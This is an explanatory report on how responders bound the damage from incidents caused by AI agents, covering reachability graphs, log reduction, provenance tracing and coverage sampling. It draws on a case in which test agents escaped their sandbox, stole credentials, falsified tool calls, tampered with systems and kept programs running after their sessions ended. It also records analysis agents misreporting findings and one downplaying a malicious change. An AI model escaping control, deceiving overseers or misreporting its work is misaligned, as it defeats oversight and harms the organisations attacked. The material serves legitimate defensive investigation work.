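The AI agents that did most of METR's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them. METR mostly describes more ordinary errors. One analysis agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Another summarised the draft change that had the misleading description without making clear that the change was malicious. When the investigators asked another agent to review the episode, it suggested that this summary might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning. One of its reasons was that the other attacking agents had approved the change.

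Results also depended on what the investigators searched for. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which investigators found only in follow-up work. METR then searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 affected transcripts. It estimated that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering under a narrow definition, and around 50% under looser ones.

METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but no human team could have read that much material in the time available. Hugging Face also relied largely on AI to detect and analyse its side of the intrusion.

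A sensible way to build a lower bound is to have an AI propose entries and a person open each important one and compare it with an outside record. This catches false additions with fairly little effort because the person reads only what the AI selected. Finding what the AI overlooked takes more work, and the only practical check is for people to read a random sample of the material it did not select.

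*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI investigators miss. The researchers attacked ten cloud servers over real network connections, then gave each model a frozen copy of the disk along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30 to 40% of the attack actions could trigger an alert, and the rest changed the disk without triggering one. The models had to reconstruct the intrusion, report the server's weaknesses and write a repair plan.

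Security experts divided the task into 280 checkpoints. At each one, a model could earn three points for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause) and two for a correct and complete repair. Of the 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. Its averages cover nine servers because it refused to work on the tenth. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, attempted all ten and scored 78.2% for detection and 58.0% for planning. No model found and repaired everything on any server.

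The models' detection rate averaged 75.4% for an intruder's files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an intruder keep access after a restart or a clean-up. A conventional scanner did much worse, scoring 43.6% and 2.1% on the same two categories. If responders miss a persistence mechanism, the incident may continue after they think it is over.

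These scores don't directly measure how much of the blast radius a model finds. A model can lose points for weak evidence about a problem that it found, and only one of the benchmark's 52 skills concerns honesty and calibration, so the results are weak evidence of how often models report damage that never occurred. The three AI models that did the marking were also among the models tested. The attacks were scripted, and scores fell as the chains of events grew longer, so a case with hundreds of agents would probably be harder. Newer models may do better, but the pattern still suggests that human investigators should spend most of their time on the areas that produced no alerts.

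### What reduced logs can still prove

Many companies thin out their logs before an incident because complete logs are so large. An operating system's audit log records every time a program opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. On a web server, such a log can grow by 3 to 33 gigabytes a day.

Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, tested how much evidence remains after audit logs are reduced. They staged six attacks and marked all the log entries that followed from the intruder's point of entry. They then applied five reduction methods, including their own LogApprox, and counted how many of the entries distinguishing the attack from normal activity remained.

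| Method | What it removes | Log removed | Attack evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving reduction | Repeated reads and writes that add no new flow of information | 23% | 100% |
| LogApprox | The same, after merging files with similar names | 65% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | Entries about files and processes that no longer exist | 38% | 96–99% |
| Dependence-preserving reduction (two versions) | Entries not needed to trace an event to its origin or, in one version, its consequences | 85% and 91% | 7–94% |

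Log size was measured on one large dataset and retained evidence on the six attacks, so the two sets of figures come from different logs. They still show that a smaller log isn't necessarily worse, since LogApprox removed more than garbage collection did but kept more of the evidence. The risk of losing evidence is greatest with the most aggressive methods, which kept less than a fifth of it in two of the six attacks.

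Aggressive reduction is reasonable when the question is how an intruder got in, because investigators rarely need every entry to answer it. In earlier research, one of the dependence-preserving methods left enough for them to identify an attack. But every affected file counts when sizing an incident, and a log that preserves one route to the cause may leave out most of the others. Garbage collection can also delete the evidence that an intruder sent data out, because network connections are short-lived.

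Even the scores of 100% may not apply when the intruder is an AI agent, because LogApprox relies on an attack looking different from a program's normal behaviour. An agent that abuses access it already has may open the same kinds of file as it does every day, and LogApprox replaces similar file names with a single pattern. The log could then show that the agent read customer files, but not which ones or how many. Causality-preserving reduction keeps the names but drops some repeated events. A count of actions from a log reduced by either method is therefore a minimum.

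Six attacks are also a small sample, and Michael and colleagues had to rebuild the competing methods from published descriptions. In *FAuST*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Inam, Goyal and colleagues (2022) studied which reduction methods work well together. A superseded American military security requirement, *The operating system must not alter original content or time ordering*, is stricter. Under it, records are no longer usable for forensic analysis if reduction changes their content or order. Read literally, that would exclude LogApprox, because it overwrites file names.

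Olegård and Axelsson (2024) argue in *When is logging sufficient?* that most of this research filters logs that nobody designed for security, when the more basic problem is to work out what a log should contain. Until there is a good answer for agents, a responder who receives a reduced log should find out which method produced it before drawing conclusions from a missing entry.

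## What could the agent have reached, and where could its effects have spread?

Responders set an upper limit on the blast radius by working out everything the agent could have touched, whether or not any record shows that it did. They need a list of the access the agent started with and a map of which credentials open which systems. They can often produce a first estimate of the limit while the agent's logs are still missing or unread.

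### Finding everything within reach

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's reach depends on its effective capabilities, which include its credentials, file permissions, network routes, and any services that will act on its behalf. These are a better starting point than the agent's job description. In a database incident the paper describes, the agent's credential worked on both the main data and the recovery copies. The operator thought of the two as separate, but nothing enforced the separation.

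Responders can put all this into a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is an identity, a credential, a system or a set of data. A link runs from a credential to each system it opens, and from a system to everything stored there. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agents' permissions, describes earlier work that defines the scope of an action's impact as every resource the actor can access in such a graph. Finding that set takes four steps:

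1. List everything the agent held when it started, including credentials, open sessions and the machine it ran on.
2. Add every system and data store that those items open.
3. Search the new systems for further credentials and add them, along with any service there that issues credentials or acts for whoever asks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round adds nothing.

In symbols, let H be what the agent held, and let N(R) be everything that steps 2 and 3 find from a set R. Then

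R₀ = H, and Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ N(Rₖ)

where ∪ means "together with". The process ends when Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. It must end, because every earlier round adds at least one point and the graph has a limited number of them.

A hypothetical firm with 40,000 customers has an agent that answers billing questions. The firm gave it one credential, a token for the ticket system.

| Round | Systems and data added | Credentials found there |
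|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Ticket-system token |
| 1 | Ticket system | Database password, which an employee pasted into a ticket |
| 2 | Customer database | Key to the backup storage, in a settings table |
| 3 | Backup storage, including payroll files | Key to the payments system |
| 4 | Nothing | Nothing |

The agent's documented access covered one system, but it could actually reach three, along with the payroll files. The payments system is excluded because it accepts its key only from the office network, and nothing the agent could reach gives access to that network. When a link has two conditions like this, responders should add the target only if the agent could have met both. If someone later finds a remote-access password in the backups, the agent could have met the second condition, and the payments system should be added.

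Real chains can be longer and move quickly. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used a credential from a compromised machine to get into an access-management service, which listed about 54 further destinations. They also stole credentials for the company's private network, which got them past the network-level protection around its source code. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

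It helps to label each link with what it allows. If the database password permits reading but not writing, the agent could have exposed up to 40,000 records through that account but could not have deleted any. A logged refusal can also remove a link. One of OpenAI's agents used temporary credentials to read details of a single Hugging Face machine, and the system refused its wider requests. That refusal applies only to those credentials, since other agents got much further with different ones.

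If the agent had a command line, responders should count everything the command line's machine and user account can do as within the agent's reach, whatever its other tools are called. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, listed the tools of one coding agent from the inside. Only 30% of them were visible when a session started, but one of those was a command line, which already let the agent produce every kind of effect on the list. Removing every tool named for a particular effect still left five of the ten effects available.

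Takashita also planted eight security holes in a trading application. A check that followed the possible paths through the program caught all eight, while the existing check, which searched for forbidden words, caught two. Takashita also built the path-following check, so its perfect score doesn't show how it would do on holes its designer hadn't thought of. The word search's low score is more informative, because many quick reviews of an agent's access work the same way.

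Agents that hand work to other agents add more starting points. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each agent passes on only part of its permissions, and part of a fixed budget for damage, then a sub-agent can reach nothing that its parent can't. Responders who know that some sub-agent misbehaved, but not which one, could then use everything the parent can reach as the upper limit. But the proof covers only permissions passed down the chain. A sub-agent that finds a password in a ticket could gain access that its parent never had, so the safe course is to run the four steps for each agent.

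Some recent work that *SoK* cites measures risk by the authority an agent perceives it has, given the information it has at the time. This measure may help predict what the agent tried first, but it is too narrow to set an upper bound on what the agent could have reached, because the agent can discover more access later.

### Access that comes and goes

A map drawn during the investigation shows only the links that exist at that time, so it may omit a link the agent used. For example, a nightly job might connect the backup storage to the database server for ten minutes and then disconnect it.

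Takashita simulated a network of 16,384 points, whose links changed in a repeating cycle of 14 steps, to measure how misleading a single observation can be. Links between the two halves of the network appeared at only one step in each cycle, so an observer checking at a random moment missed them 93% of the time. The chance of seeing them rose only in proportion to the time spent watching, so an observer who watched 7 of the 14 steps had a 50% chance. Keeping the halves apart permanently required blocking 8,192 links.

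The simulated network was designed to be an extreme case. When Takashita compared single daily snapshots of the internet's main connections with two years of them, the two-year record required blocking at most about twice as many links, after allowing for growth. A typical company network is probably closer to the internet than to the simulation, but credentials that expire after an hour and machines that exist for one task make it more like the simulation.

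Responders should include every link that existed at any time during the incident. They can then remove any path whose links could not have been used in the required order. If the database server's backup connection was open only from 1:00 to 1:10 and the agent first reached the server at 3:00, the agent could not have used that connection that night. Removing a path requires reliable times for both events, so paths with uncertain times should stay in.

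### Limits from time, rate and traffic

An agent can often reach far more than it has time to touch. *The AI Incident Runbook*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, proposes estimating the blast radius as scope × velocity × detection window. In its example, an agent with access to two million patient records processes 1,000 a day and runs unnoticed for 30 days, which gives 30,000 affected interactions.

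The idea is sound but the formula is wrong, and the example doesn't follow it. Multiplying all three numbers would give 60 billion. The 30,000 comes from speed multiplied by time, while the two million is a separate cap. For an agent that can reach N records and can read at most r of them an hour for t hours, the correct limit is

records read ≤ min(N, r × t)

where min means the smaller of the two. The rate has to be one that some system enforced, and the agent's usual speed doesn't qualify.

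In the billing example, the agent ran for six hours, but logs survive for only four of them. Those logs show that it read the records of at least 200 customers. At the same pace, it would have read about 100 more in the two unlogged hours, but it may not have kept that pace. An agent that has just found a way to export a whole table can go thousands of times faster. If the database accepts 60 queries a minute and returns one customer per query, the agent could have read at most 7,200 customers' records in those two hours. If each query can return 100 customers, the maximum rises to 720,000, so the query limit doesn't narrow the estimate for a firm with 40,000 customers.

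The firm's network log shows that 24 MB left the network in the unlogged hours, but this doesn't lower the ceiling of 40,000. Uncompressed, a full customer record takes up 2 KB, so 24 MB could hold 12,000 records. If the agent compressed them to 0.5 KB each before sending them, 24 MB could hold 48,000, which is more than the firm has customers.

The whole customer table could have left if it compresses to under 24 MB, or 600 bytes for each of the 40,000 customers. The firm can check this by compressing its own copy. A result above 24 MB is less conclusive, because the agent could have sent only some of the columns. At 25 bytes each, all 40,000 email addresses would take up only 1 MB, and they may be enough for a fraudster. The firm should therefore repeat the test with the smallest set of columns that could cause harm.

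Outbound traffic puts an upper limit only on how much data left the network. The agent could have read all 40,000 records and sent nothing, or copied them into a folder that every employee can open. To estimate the most it could have read, the firm needs to know how much traffic went from the database to the agent's machine. If the database sent 10 MB over a connection that doesn't compress data, the agent received at most 5,000 full records. If the language model runs on an outside provider's computers, every record the model itself reads has to leave the network, so outbound traffic also limits how much the model could have read. A script on the agent's machine could still have read the rest locally.

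None of these figures limits damage done inside the database. One short command can delete all 40,000 records, and it produces almost no traffic.

| Limit | What it caps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Running time × enforced request rate | Requests made | The agent held several credentials, each with its own allowance, or left a program running |
| Requests × largest permitted result | Records returned | Another route to the data has no cap |
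| Traffic from the database to the agent | Data the agent received | The connection compresses data, or the agent asked for only a few columns |
| Outbound traffic | Data that left the network | The same, or the data left through an unmetered connection |
| Free storage on the agent's machine | Data it kept at any one moment | The agent sent data on and reused the space |

The running time should include any programs the agent started, since one in the OpenAI case was still posting hours after its agent's transcript ended. Unless the billing firm can rule out both compression and partial records, its estimate ranges from 200 to 40,000 customers.

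### Following effects through a database

So far the ceiling covers only what the agent could touch directly. If the agent changed something incorrectly, other programs may have read the change and passed on the error. An agent that wrongly alters a customer's discount affects the next invoice, then the revenue report, and perhaps a tax payment.

Database researchers worked out how to trace the spread of damage well before AI agents. In 2002, Ammann, Jajodia and Liu published a method for recovering from malicious transactions. Liu and Jajodia's *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance* defines the terms. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. Transaction B depends on transaction A if B reads an item that A changed and no other transaction changed it in between. Following these dependencies from a malicious transaction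 identifies every transaction it affected, directly or through others, and everything those transactions wrote counts as damaged.

In the paper's example, one malicious transaction changes two items, and four innocent transactions follow. Three of them read damaged items and write to others, and by the end all five items are damaged. The remaining transaction needs no repair because it reads and writes an item that is still undamaged, although a later transaction damages that item. An investigator who relied on timing alone would have wrongly flagged this transaction because it ran after the malicious one. A transaction can also clean a damaged item by overwriting it without reading anything damaged, which stops the damage from spreading further through that item.

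The method depends on knowing what each transaction read. Sobhan and Panda point out in *Reorganization of the Database Log for Information Warfare Data Recovery* that traditional database logs record an item's value before and after each change but do not record reads. They conclude that a complete damage assessment is impossible with such logs.

Responders can still set an upper bound by counting everything the agent could have affected. Suppose the billing agent changed one discount, and 500 transactions ran before anyone noticed. A record of reads might show that six of them used the discount. Without that record, any of the 500 might have used it, so the upper bound is 500. If the firm leaves some out only because they look unrelated, the count becomes an estimate, not an upper bound. Knowledge of the software can sometimes replace the missing record. If 300 of the transactions came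 from a program whose code never reads discounts or anything calculated from them, the firm can safely exclude those.

### Provenance graphs and the dependence explosion

The same reasoning works for whole computers. A provenance graph links programs, files and network connections by recording which ones read from or wrote to others. An investigator can start from a suspicious file and follow the links forward to everything it might have influenced.

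Operating systems usually record that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether what it wrote depended on what it read. Investigators therefore have to assume that everything a program wrote depended on everything it had read earlier, which leads to what researchers call a dependence explosion. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) notes that a program with m inputs and n outputs then has up to m × n possible flows of information, compared with about m + n when the records pair inputs with outputs. For a mail program that has read 100 messages and written 50 files, that is 5,000 possible flows instead of about 150.

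*Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, by Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, measured dependence explosion on data from staged attacks. Treating every possible dependence as real produced graphs with 111,082 points in total. Their method reduced this to 2,833 and shrank the graph for a typical attack about 35-fold. *SLEUTH* (2018) describes an earlier system from the same team, which started from forward graphs with millions of links and cut them by a factor of 100 to 500. Tracing backwards to find the cause of an attack has the same problem. In a data leak that *SPARSE* (2024) examines, it produced about 200,000 links, of which about 22 belonged to the critical part.

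Nobody can read graphs of that size. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers wanted graphs with about 10 to 100 links.

The pruned graphs are useful for finding out what happened, but they don't give an upper limit on how far the effects could have spread. Hossain and colleagues assume that if malicious input takes over an ordinary program, it will do so soon after the program reads it, so their method gradually stops treating that program's output as suspect. The method missed no relevant points in their tests, where the organisers knew exactly what the attackers had done. Responders to a live incident don't have that record to check against, and an AI agent can act hours later on something it read at the start of its run. Responders can use a pruned graph to decide where to look first,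 but they should use the full graph to estimate the upper limit.

The full graph grows the longer investigators wait to build it. In one staged attack, a remote-access program stayed in use for the rest of the recording, and even the pruned graph had about 2,000 points. Hossain and colleagues found that building the graph within ten minutes of the attack would have given just 20. Copying the logs early also keeps later, mostly harmless activity out of the count.

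More detailed recording solves most of the problem, but it makes programs two to ten times slower and requires changes that software vendors rarely ship, so few responders will have it when an incident starts.

### When the program in the middle is an agent

This kind of tracing is especially hard with language-model agents. Everything an agent has read in a run may influence its next action, so an investigator who knows only the inputs and outputs has to link each output to every earlier input.

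*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways that something an agent reads can affect what it later does. The agent may repeat the content, often in different words. The content may change which action the agent chooses without appearing in the action. Or the agent may store the content in memory and use it days later, in a session with no visible connection to the first. Searching for matching text finds few of these effects. Flagging every case where an agent read a web page and then wrote a report finds more, but it also flags ordinary research.

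Their system tests whether suspect content influenced a decision by removing it or replacing it with something neutral, then checking whether the agent would still have acted the same way. On 400 test scenarios built by its own developers, the system found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it flagged were real. These are good results for finding likely damage, but the system still missed about one real flow in 15, even with full logs. Failing to find a flow is therefore not enough reason to remove anything from the ceiling.

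An error lasts longer when an agent stores it in memory. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how to repair an agent that has acted on a false or outdated memory. Their method follows recorded dependencies from the bad memory to every claim, plan, action and new memory that used it. It then keeps any item that also has support from an unaffected source. They argue that following the dependencies alone would over-count the affected items, because a claim can cite a bad memory and still be right.

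The second step can keep work that is partly based on bad information. For example, it keeps a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget if one good source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the bad memory. That may be reasonable for saving useful work, but it is too lenient for estimating an upper bound on the incident's effects. The method also misses any effect if nobody recorded the link to it.

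On 150 test cases, the method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time. When the agent kept using the repaired memory, the failure recurred at a rate of 26.6%. A broader repair, in which a language model judged what to redo, had a recurrence rate of 12.1% but fixed fewer answers at first. Neither approach can undo emails or payments the agent has already sent, so those effects stay in the blast radius even after the agent's own state is clean.

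### What one run leaves for the next

An agent's effects can also spread through files that another agent finds. On 19 July 2026, agents running on a different model in a separate OpenAI test found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the package store readable without signing in. They used these to regain administrator access. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time.

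The ceiling therefore has to cover a run's reach after the run ends. Any file the run left in a shared place is a new point in the graph, linked to everyone who could read it. Responders have to include what those readers could have done until someone deletes the file and revokes any access it grants.

Cutting off the network may not be enough to contain an agent's effects. Takashita counted six channels, none of them the network, through which one coding agent could carry something past a reset into its next session.

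When an agent alters a shared file, any machine that could have fetched it belongs in the ceiling until responders have ruled that machine out. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package store with one of their own. Any test machine that fetched the image afterwards could have run the agents' version. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that another workload had fetched or run it. The replacement therefore goes in the floor, and the machines that could have fetched it stay in the ceiling unless the store's download records are complete enough to exclude them.

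### Unknown flaws and stolen credentials

The main objection to computing a ceiling this way is that agents don't always stay within their permissions. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI took its compromised package store offline. On 5 and 6 July it also removed a shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known weak points, and tests resumed on 7 July. From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, where they found credentials that strangers had left exposed. A ceiling calculated from permissions on 7 July would have left out both the internet and Hugging Face.

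Responders do better to recompute the set from access the agent has demonstrated than to add every flaw that might exist, which would raise the ceiling to every computer in the world. When evidence places the agent somewhere outside the computed set, responders add that place to the starting list and run the four steps again. They should also add the method the agent used to get there. If it broke through one copy of a program, every other copy it could contact belongs in the set.

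At OpenAI, agents had already used another flaw in the same package store to reach the internet by 26 May, and an internal team saw some disallowed internet access around that time. Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month. Recomputing the ceiling from those facts would have put both the internet and Hugging Face inside it six weeks before the July break-out, even though the July flaw was still unknown.

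Responders can add to the graph only the access they know about, so any ceiling they calculate from it is conditional. It is sensible to write the condition beside the number, as in "at most 40,000 customers, provided the agent used no undiscovered route." Measured traffic is valuable because it doesn't depend on the graph. If the meter covered every way out of the network and the agent couldn't tamper with it, then 24 MB of measured traffic is all that left the network, even if the agent exploited an unknown flaw in the database.

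### Containing everything within reach

Responders have to decide what to lock down before they know which parts of the reachable set the agent used. Liu and Jajodia propose first locking down more than necessary, then releasing the excess in stages. The first phase blocks access to every item that might be damaged, which can be quick because it doesn't require an exact assessment. Later phases release undamaged items until only the damaged ones remain blocked. Only the last phase has to wait for the damage assessment. If the first phase blocks every damaged item, the damage can't spread while the investigation continues.

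The drawback is that people lose access to sound data for a while. Timestamps can limit this in a database, because a malicious change can't have damaged an item last updated before it. If 30,000 of a database's million items have changed since the agent's first bad write, the firm can leave the other 970,000 in use. Quickly guessing which 900 items are most likely to be damaged and blocking only those would cause less disruption, but any damaged item the guess missed could spread the error further.

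For credentials, containment means replacing every one the agent could have reached. The billing firm should change the database password, the backup key and the payments key, even though no record shows that the agent found any of them. If the firm changed only the password, the agent could still use a backup key it had already copied. The firm should work outwards from what the agent held at the start. If it changes the backup key first and saves the new one in the same settings table, anyone with the old database password can read it.

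A breach in August 2025 shows the danger of containing only what investigators have seen. An intruder stole access tokens from Drift, a sales chat application owned by Salesloft. The tokens let Drift act inside its customers' other software. Google's researchers treated the intruder as a human adversary rather than an AI agent. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August to export large amounts of data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

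On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens 19 days after the intruder had used them. It also told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised, and to replace them. Unlike the first statement of scope, which was based on the activity investigators could see, this advice was based on what the stolen tokens could open.

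The intruder also searched the exported data for more credentials, including cloud access keys and passwords, much as an investigator would in step 3 of the algorithm. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised customers to search their own Salesforce data for credentials and replace any they found. Google later put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a count of confirmed victims.

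Mapping the tokens also ruled out some accounts. The email tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruder could not have used them to reach other accounts in the same companies' Google Workspace domains.

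## How much of the agent's activity do the surviving records capture?

Coverage is the share of an agent's activity that the surviving records capture. Responders can measure it by message tracing. They take known effects, such as messages the agent posted, and search the records for the action that caused each one. If they find the action behind 80 of 100 effects, the records capture about 80% of activity of that kind. Responders can use this figure to correct a count taken from incomplete records, or to decide that the records are too incomplete to support a count.

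### From a sample of effects to an estimate

Suppose a firm's support agent sent 1,800 emails during an incident. The mail server's log lists every one, but some of the agent's transcripts are missing. An investigator draws 100 emails at random from the log, searches the surviving transcripts for the tool call that sent each one, and finds it for 80 of them. The estimate of coverage is k/n, where n is the number of effects sampled and k is the number traced to a surviving record, so here it is 80%.

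Like any figure from a sample, this one needs a confidence interval. The exact binomial interval gives the range of coverage values that fit the result reasonably well. Its lower limit is the coverage at which a sample would produce k or more successes only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the coverage at which a sample would produce k or fewer only 2.5% of the time. In symbols,

P(X ≥ k | c_low) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | c_high) = 0.025

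where X is the number traced in a random sample of n. At coverage c, the chance of tracing exactly x effects is C(n, x) × cˣ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ˣ, and C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. For 80 of 100, the interval runs from 71% to 87%. The simpler formula in most textbooks breaks down in small samples and near 0 or 100%. For 99 of 100, it gives an upper limit above 100%.

Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. To estimate coverage to within about five percentage points, an investigator needs to trace roughly 140 effects if coverage is near 90%, and roughly 380 if it is near 50%.

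Coverage is most useful for actions that left no trace outside the agent's own records. Suppose the firm's transcripts contain 40 commands that copied customer files into a local folder, and no other log recorded the copying. Then

estimated total = observed count ÷ coverage

which gives 40 ÷ 0.80 = 50 commands. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 80% gives a range of 46 to 56. The real uncertainty is a little wider, because chance also helped decide which 40 commands survived. A bigger worry is that the calculation assumes the firm lost copying commands at the same rate as emails. If the agent did most of its copying late in each run, and transcripts tend to end early, 50 is too low.

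The search for missing transcripts has to start from the effects of the agents' actions. METR also built a second collection of messages from the agents' transcripts. It contained about 110,000 messages that seemed distinct, far more than the agents had posted. METR thinks most of the excess is messages that agents tried and failed to post. The collection helped with sorting messages by subject, but it couldn't be used to find missing transcripts because every message in it came from a transcript METR already had.

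### Tracing in the Hugging Face case

In August 2026, METR twice traced known messages on the agents' main board in OpenAI's package store to find out how much of the agents' activity its transcripts captured.

In early August, METR had about 285 transcripts. An AI analysis agent took 100 random messages, leaving out shared files, and looked for the agents that had written and read each one. From that context, METR judged that 15 of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, but it could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more closely for the writers of the same 15 messages and found them for six.

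OpenAI then repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 random messages, kept the 300 or so that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those to a writer in one of the 285 transcripts.

By the middle of the month METR had about 1,300 transcripts. It sampled another 100 messages, dated 7 to 13 July and on any subject, and had an analysis agent search for the exact tool call that wrote each one. The analysis agent found the call for 93 messages. For another six, METR believes it found the agent responsible, or the agent whose script sent the message, but not the call itself.

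METR published no intervals, but its counts are enough to calculate them:

| Transcripts and search | Traced | Share | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, METR's search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| About 285, OpenAI's closer search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| About 1,300, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
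| About 1,300, at least the agent found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95–100% |

METR concluded early on that it held records of only a minority of the attack-related activity. That conclusion rested on the result of three out of 15, which narrowly supports it because the whole interval lies below 50%. A result of six out of 15 would not have supported it. OpenAI's larger sample settled the question.

OpenAI's result reached METR as "roughly 30%", although the share traced was 25%. The difference is an allowance for failed searches. An investigator traces an effect only if the record exists and the search finds it, so

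share traced = coverage × share of existing records that the search finds

If coverage was 30%, a result of 25% means the search found about 83% of the messages it could have found. That is plausible, since METR's first search of the 15 messages found only half as many as OpenAI's second search. Still, 30% is at the top of the interval, and OpenAI measured 25%.

For the final set, METR concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of relevant activity on the board. That is a fair reading of 99 in 100, but the lower limit before rounding is 94.6%, so the sample alone doesn't rule out a figure below 95%. Ten more messages, all successfully traced, would have raised that limit above 95%. METR also estimated that it had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board, which matches the 93 in 100, though the interval extends down to 86%. The rows in METR's breakdown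 of the 100 messages add up to 101, so one count may be off by one, which would move the lower limits by a point or two.

An investigator can rely on the 99% figure when deciding which agents took part, but should use the 93% figure when counting what they did. With this much activity, even high coverage leaves a lot out. If 7% of roughly 63,000 messages have no recorded action behind them, that is about 4,400 messages, with an interval of 1,800 to 8,800.

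The 25% and 93% figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covers only messages about the attack and the later one covers messages on every subject. METR would have needed a new sample of attack messages to know how much its coverage of the attack had improved.

Most of the failures had an identifiable cause. Agents posted three of the messages after their transcripts had ended. One agent wrote two more during a period whose records a container reset had erased. This clustering suggests that records disappear in blocks. A missing stretch of transcript omits everything the agent did in that time, including actions that never led to a message. The clustering doesn't invalidate the interval for the share of messages, because METR drew messages at random.

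### Checking the result another way

METR estimated, without relying on messages, that container resets had erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity. It worked out the length of some resets fairly confidently and assumed that the rest had lasted about as long. By this calculation, resets had erased 7.5% of the time the agents ran after discovering the board. METR thought this figure was too high and lowered it, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't check the adjustment.

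The tracing sample gives the lower figure some support. Two of the 100 messages fell in erased stretches, and the exact confidence interval for that share, 0.2% to 7.0%, includes the lower figure of 3 to 4% and narrowly excludes 7.5%. The comparison is rough because the sample gives a share of messages, the two figures are shares of running time, and agents didn't post at a steady rate.

The agreement also applies only to resets, which accounted for two of the sampled failures. Transcripts that ended early accounted for three, and METR had no second estimate for those.

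A responder can often make a similar check by comparing the hours in the billing records with the hours that the transcripts span.

### What the sample leaves out

Message tracing measures coverage only for items in the sampling frame, the list the sample is drawn from. METR's frame was the non-file messages on one message board over seven days.

The sample excludes agents that never posted on the board, and only about 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of runs used it. An agent that attacked something alone and told nobody could not have appeared in the sample. It would probably have been missing from the transcripts too, because OpenAI selected most of the final set by searching for the board's address. Finding nearly all of the board's messages in those transcripts therefore mainly confirms that the search worked. METR's figure of 700 attackers also counts only agents that participated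 on the board.

Even among agents that posted, the share of messages captured can differ from the share of agents captured. The 1,200 agents posted about 50 messages each on average. Suppose another 120 agents, missing from the dataset, had each posted once. Their messages would make up 0.2% of the total, and a random sample of 100 messages would include none of them 83% of the time. METR could then have traced nearly every message but missed one agent in 11.

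The early data show that the share of messages covered by transcripts can differ widely from the share of agents covered. The agents in the first 285 transcripts wrote about 25% of the attack messages. If all 285 had joined the attack, dividing by 25% would have given 1,140 attackers, but METR later counted about 700. Those 285 agents may have posted less than the others. To estimate the number of agents, a responder should sample from a list of runs, such as a launch log, and check how many of the sampled runs have transcripts.

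OpenAI picked the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so the set's 25% coverage applies only to attack messages. Responders can't assume the same figure for the agents' other work. How METR chose the 15 attack messages may also have biased its early estimate upwards. It judged relevance partly from the transcripts of agents that wrote or read a message, so an attack message would have been harder to recognise if the set included no transcript from its writer or readers.

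METR left files out of its samples, and files contained much of the code the agents shared. The post on the board that most influenced other agents, by METR's own measure, was a bundle of code. A random sample of messages also gives a routine greeting the same weight as the announcement of a stolen credential. It would make sense for a responder to draw a second sample from only the most serious known effects, where a missing record matters most.

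Activity outside the frame puts limits on overall coverage, as long as someone can estimate how much of it there was. If a share f of all activity is in the frame, and coverage there is c, then

f × c ≤ overall coverage ≤ f × c + (1 − f)

The lower limit assumes that the records capture nothing outside the frame, and the upper limit assumes that they capture everything there. The agents also exchanged messages elsewhere in the package store, for example by editing the descriptive fields of stored files. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the store during this period. METR found that estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. With f at 95% and c at 93%, overall coverage is between 88% and 93%, before allowing for chance.

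The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of f. OpenAI says its responders disabled 311 repositories on 20 July in the store that agents had used to communicate. That count covers a longer period and doesn't measure how busy each repository was, but it suggests that a responder who finds one channel should look for others. METR thinks that channels outside the store, such as datasets on Hugging Face, carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

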